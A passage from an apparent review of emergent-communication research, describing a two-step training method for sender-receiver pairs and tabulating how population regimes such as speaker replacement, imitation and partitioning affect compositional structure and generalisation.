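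The researchers helped these pairs by choosing which properties the objects shared, matching the number of words to the number of concepts and setting the length of the messages. When the sender received only one object at a time in the first step, the match between words and concepts was close to random. The two-step method also did not consistently help pairs that produced discrete messages with Gumbel-softmax or another alternative to the codebook. The experiment therefore shows that a fixed pair can learn a fully compositional code, but not that it would discover the relevant concepts by itself. *Developmentally motivated emergence of compositional communication via template transfer* (2019) had proposed a similar progression, in which habits from simple games encourage a compositional code in a later, more complex game.

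The table below shows which parts of a chain each regime keeps. The games and measures differ too much between rows to compare effect sizes.

| Regime | Untrained learners | Inherited messages | Structure | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One speaker, new listeners (Li and Bowling) | Listeners only | No | Rose slightly | Not measured |
| Gradual replacement (Cogswell and colleagues) | Both roles | Only through play | Inferred from generalisation | Improved |
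| Frequent replacement (Dagan and colleagues) | Both roles | Only through play | No control without turnover | Not measured |
| Bayesian learners with several teachers (Keur) | Yes | Yes | Could emerge with a weaker bias | Not reported |
| Communities of autoencoders (Tieleman and colleagues) | No | No | Compositionality not measured | Not measured |
| Larger populations (Chaabouni and colleagues) | No | No | Not reported | No consistent change |
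| Larger populations with imitation (Chaabouni and colleagues) | No | Yes, from the best speaker | Not reported | Improved slightly |
| Partitioned populations (Michel and colleagues) | No | No | Rose with population size | Near 100% with or without partitioning |
| Fixed pair, single concepts first (Carmeli and colleagues) | No | No | Rose sharply, except with QR codes | Improved, except with QR codes |
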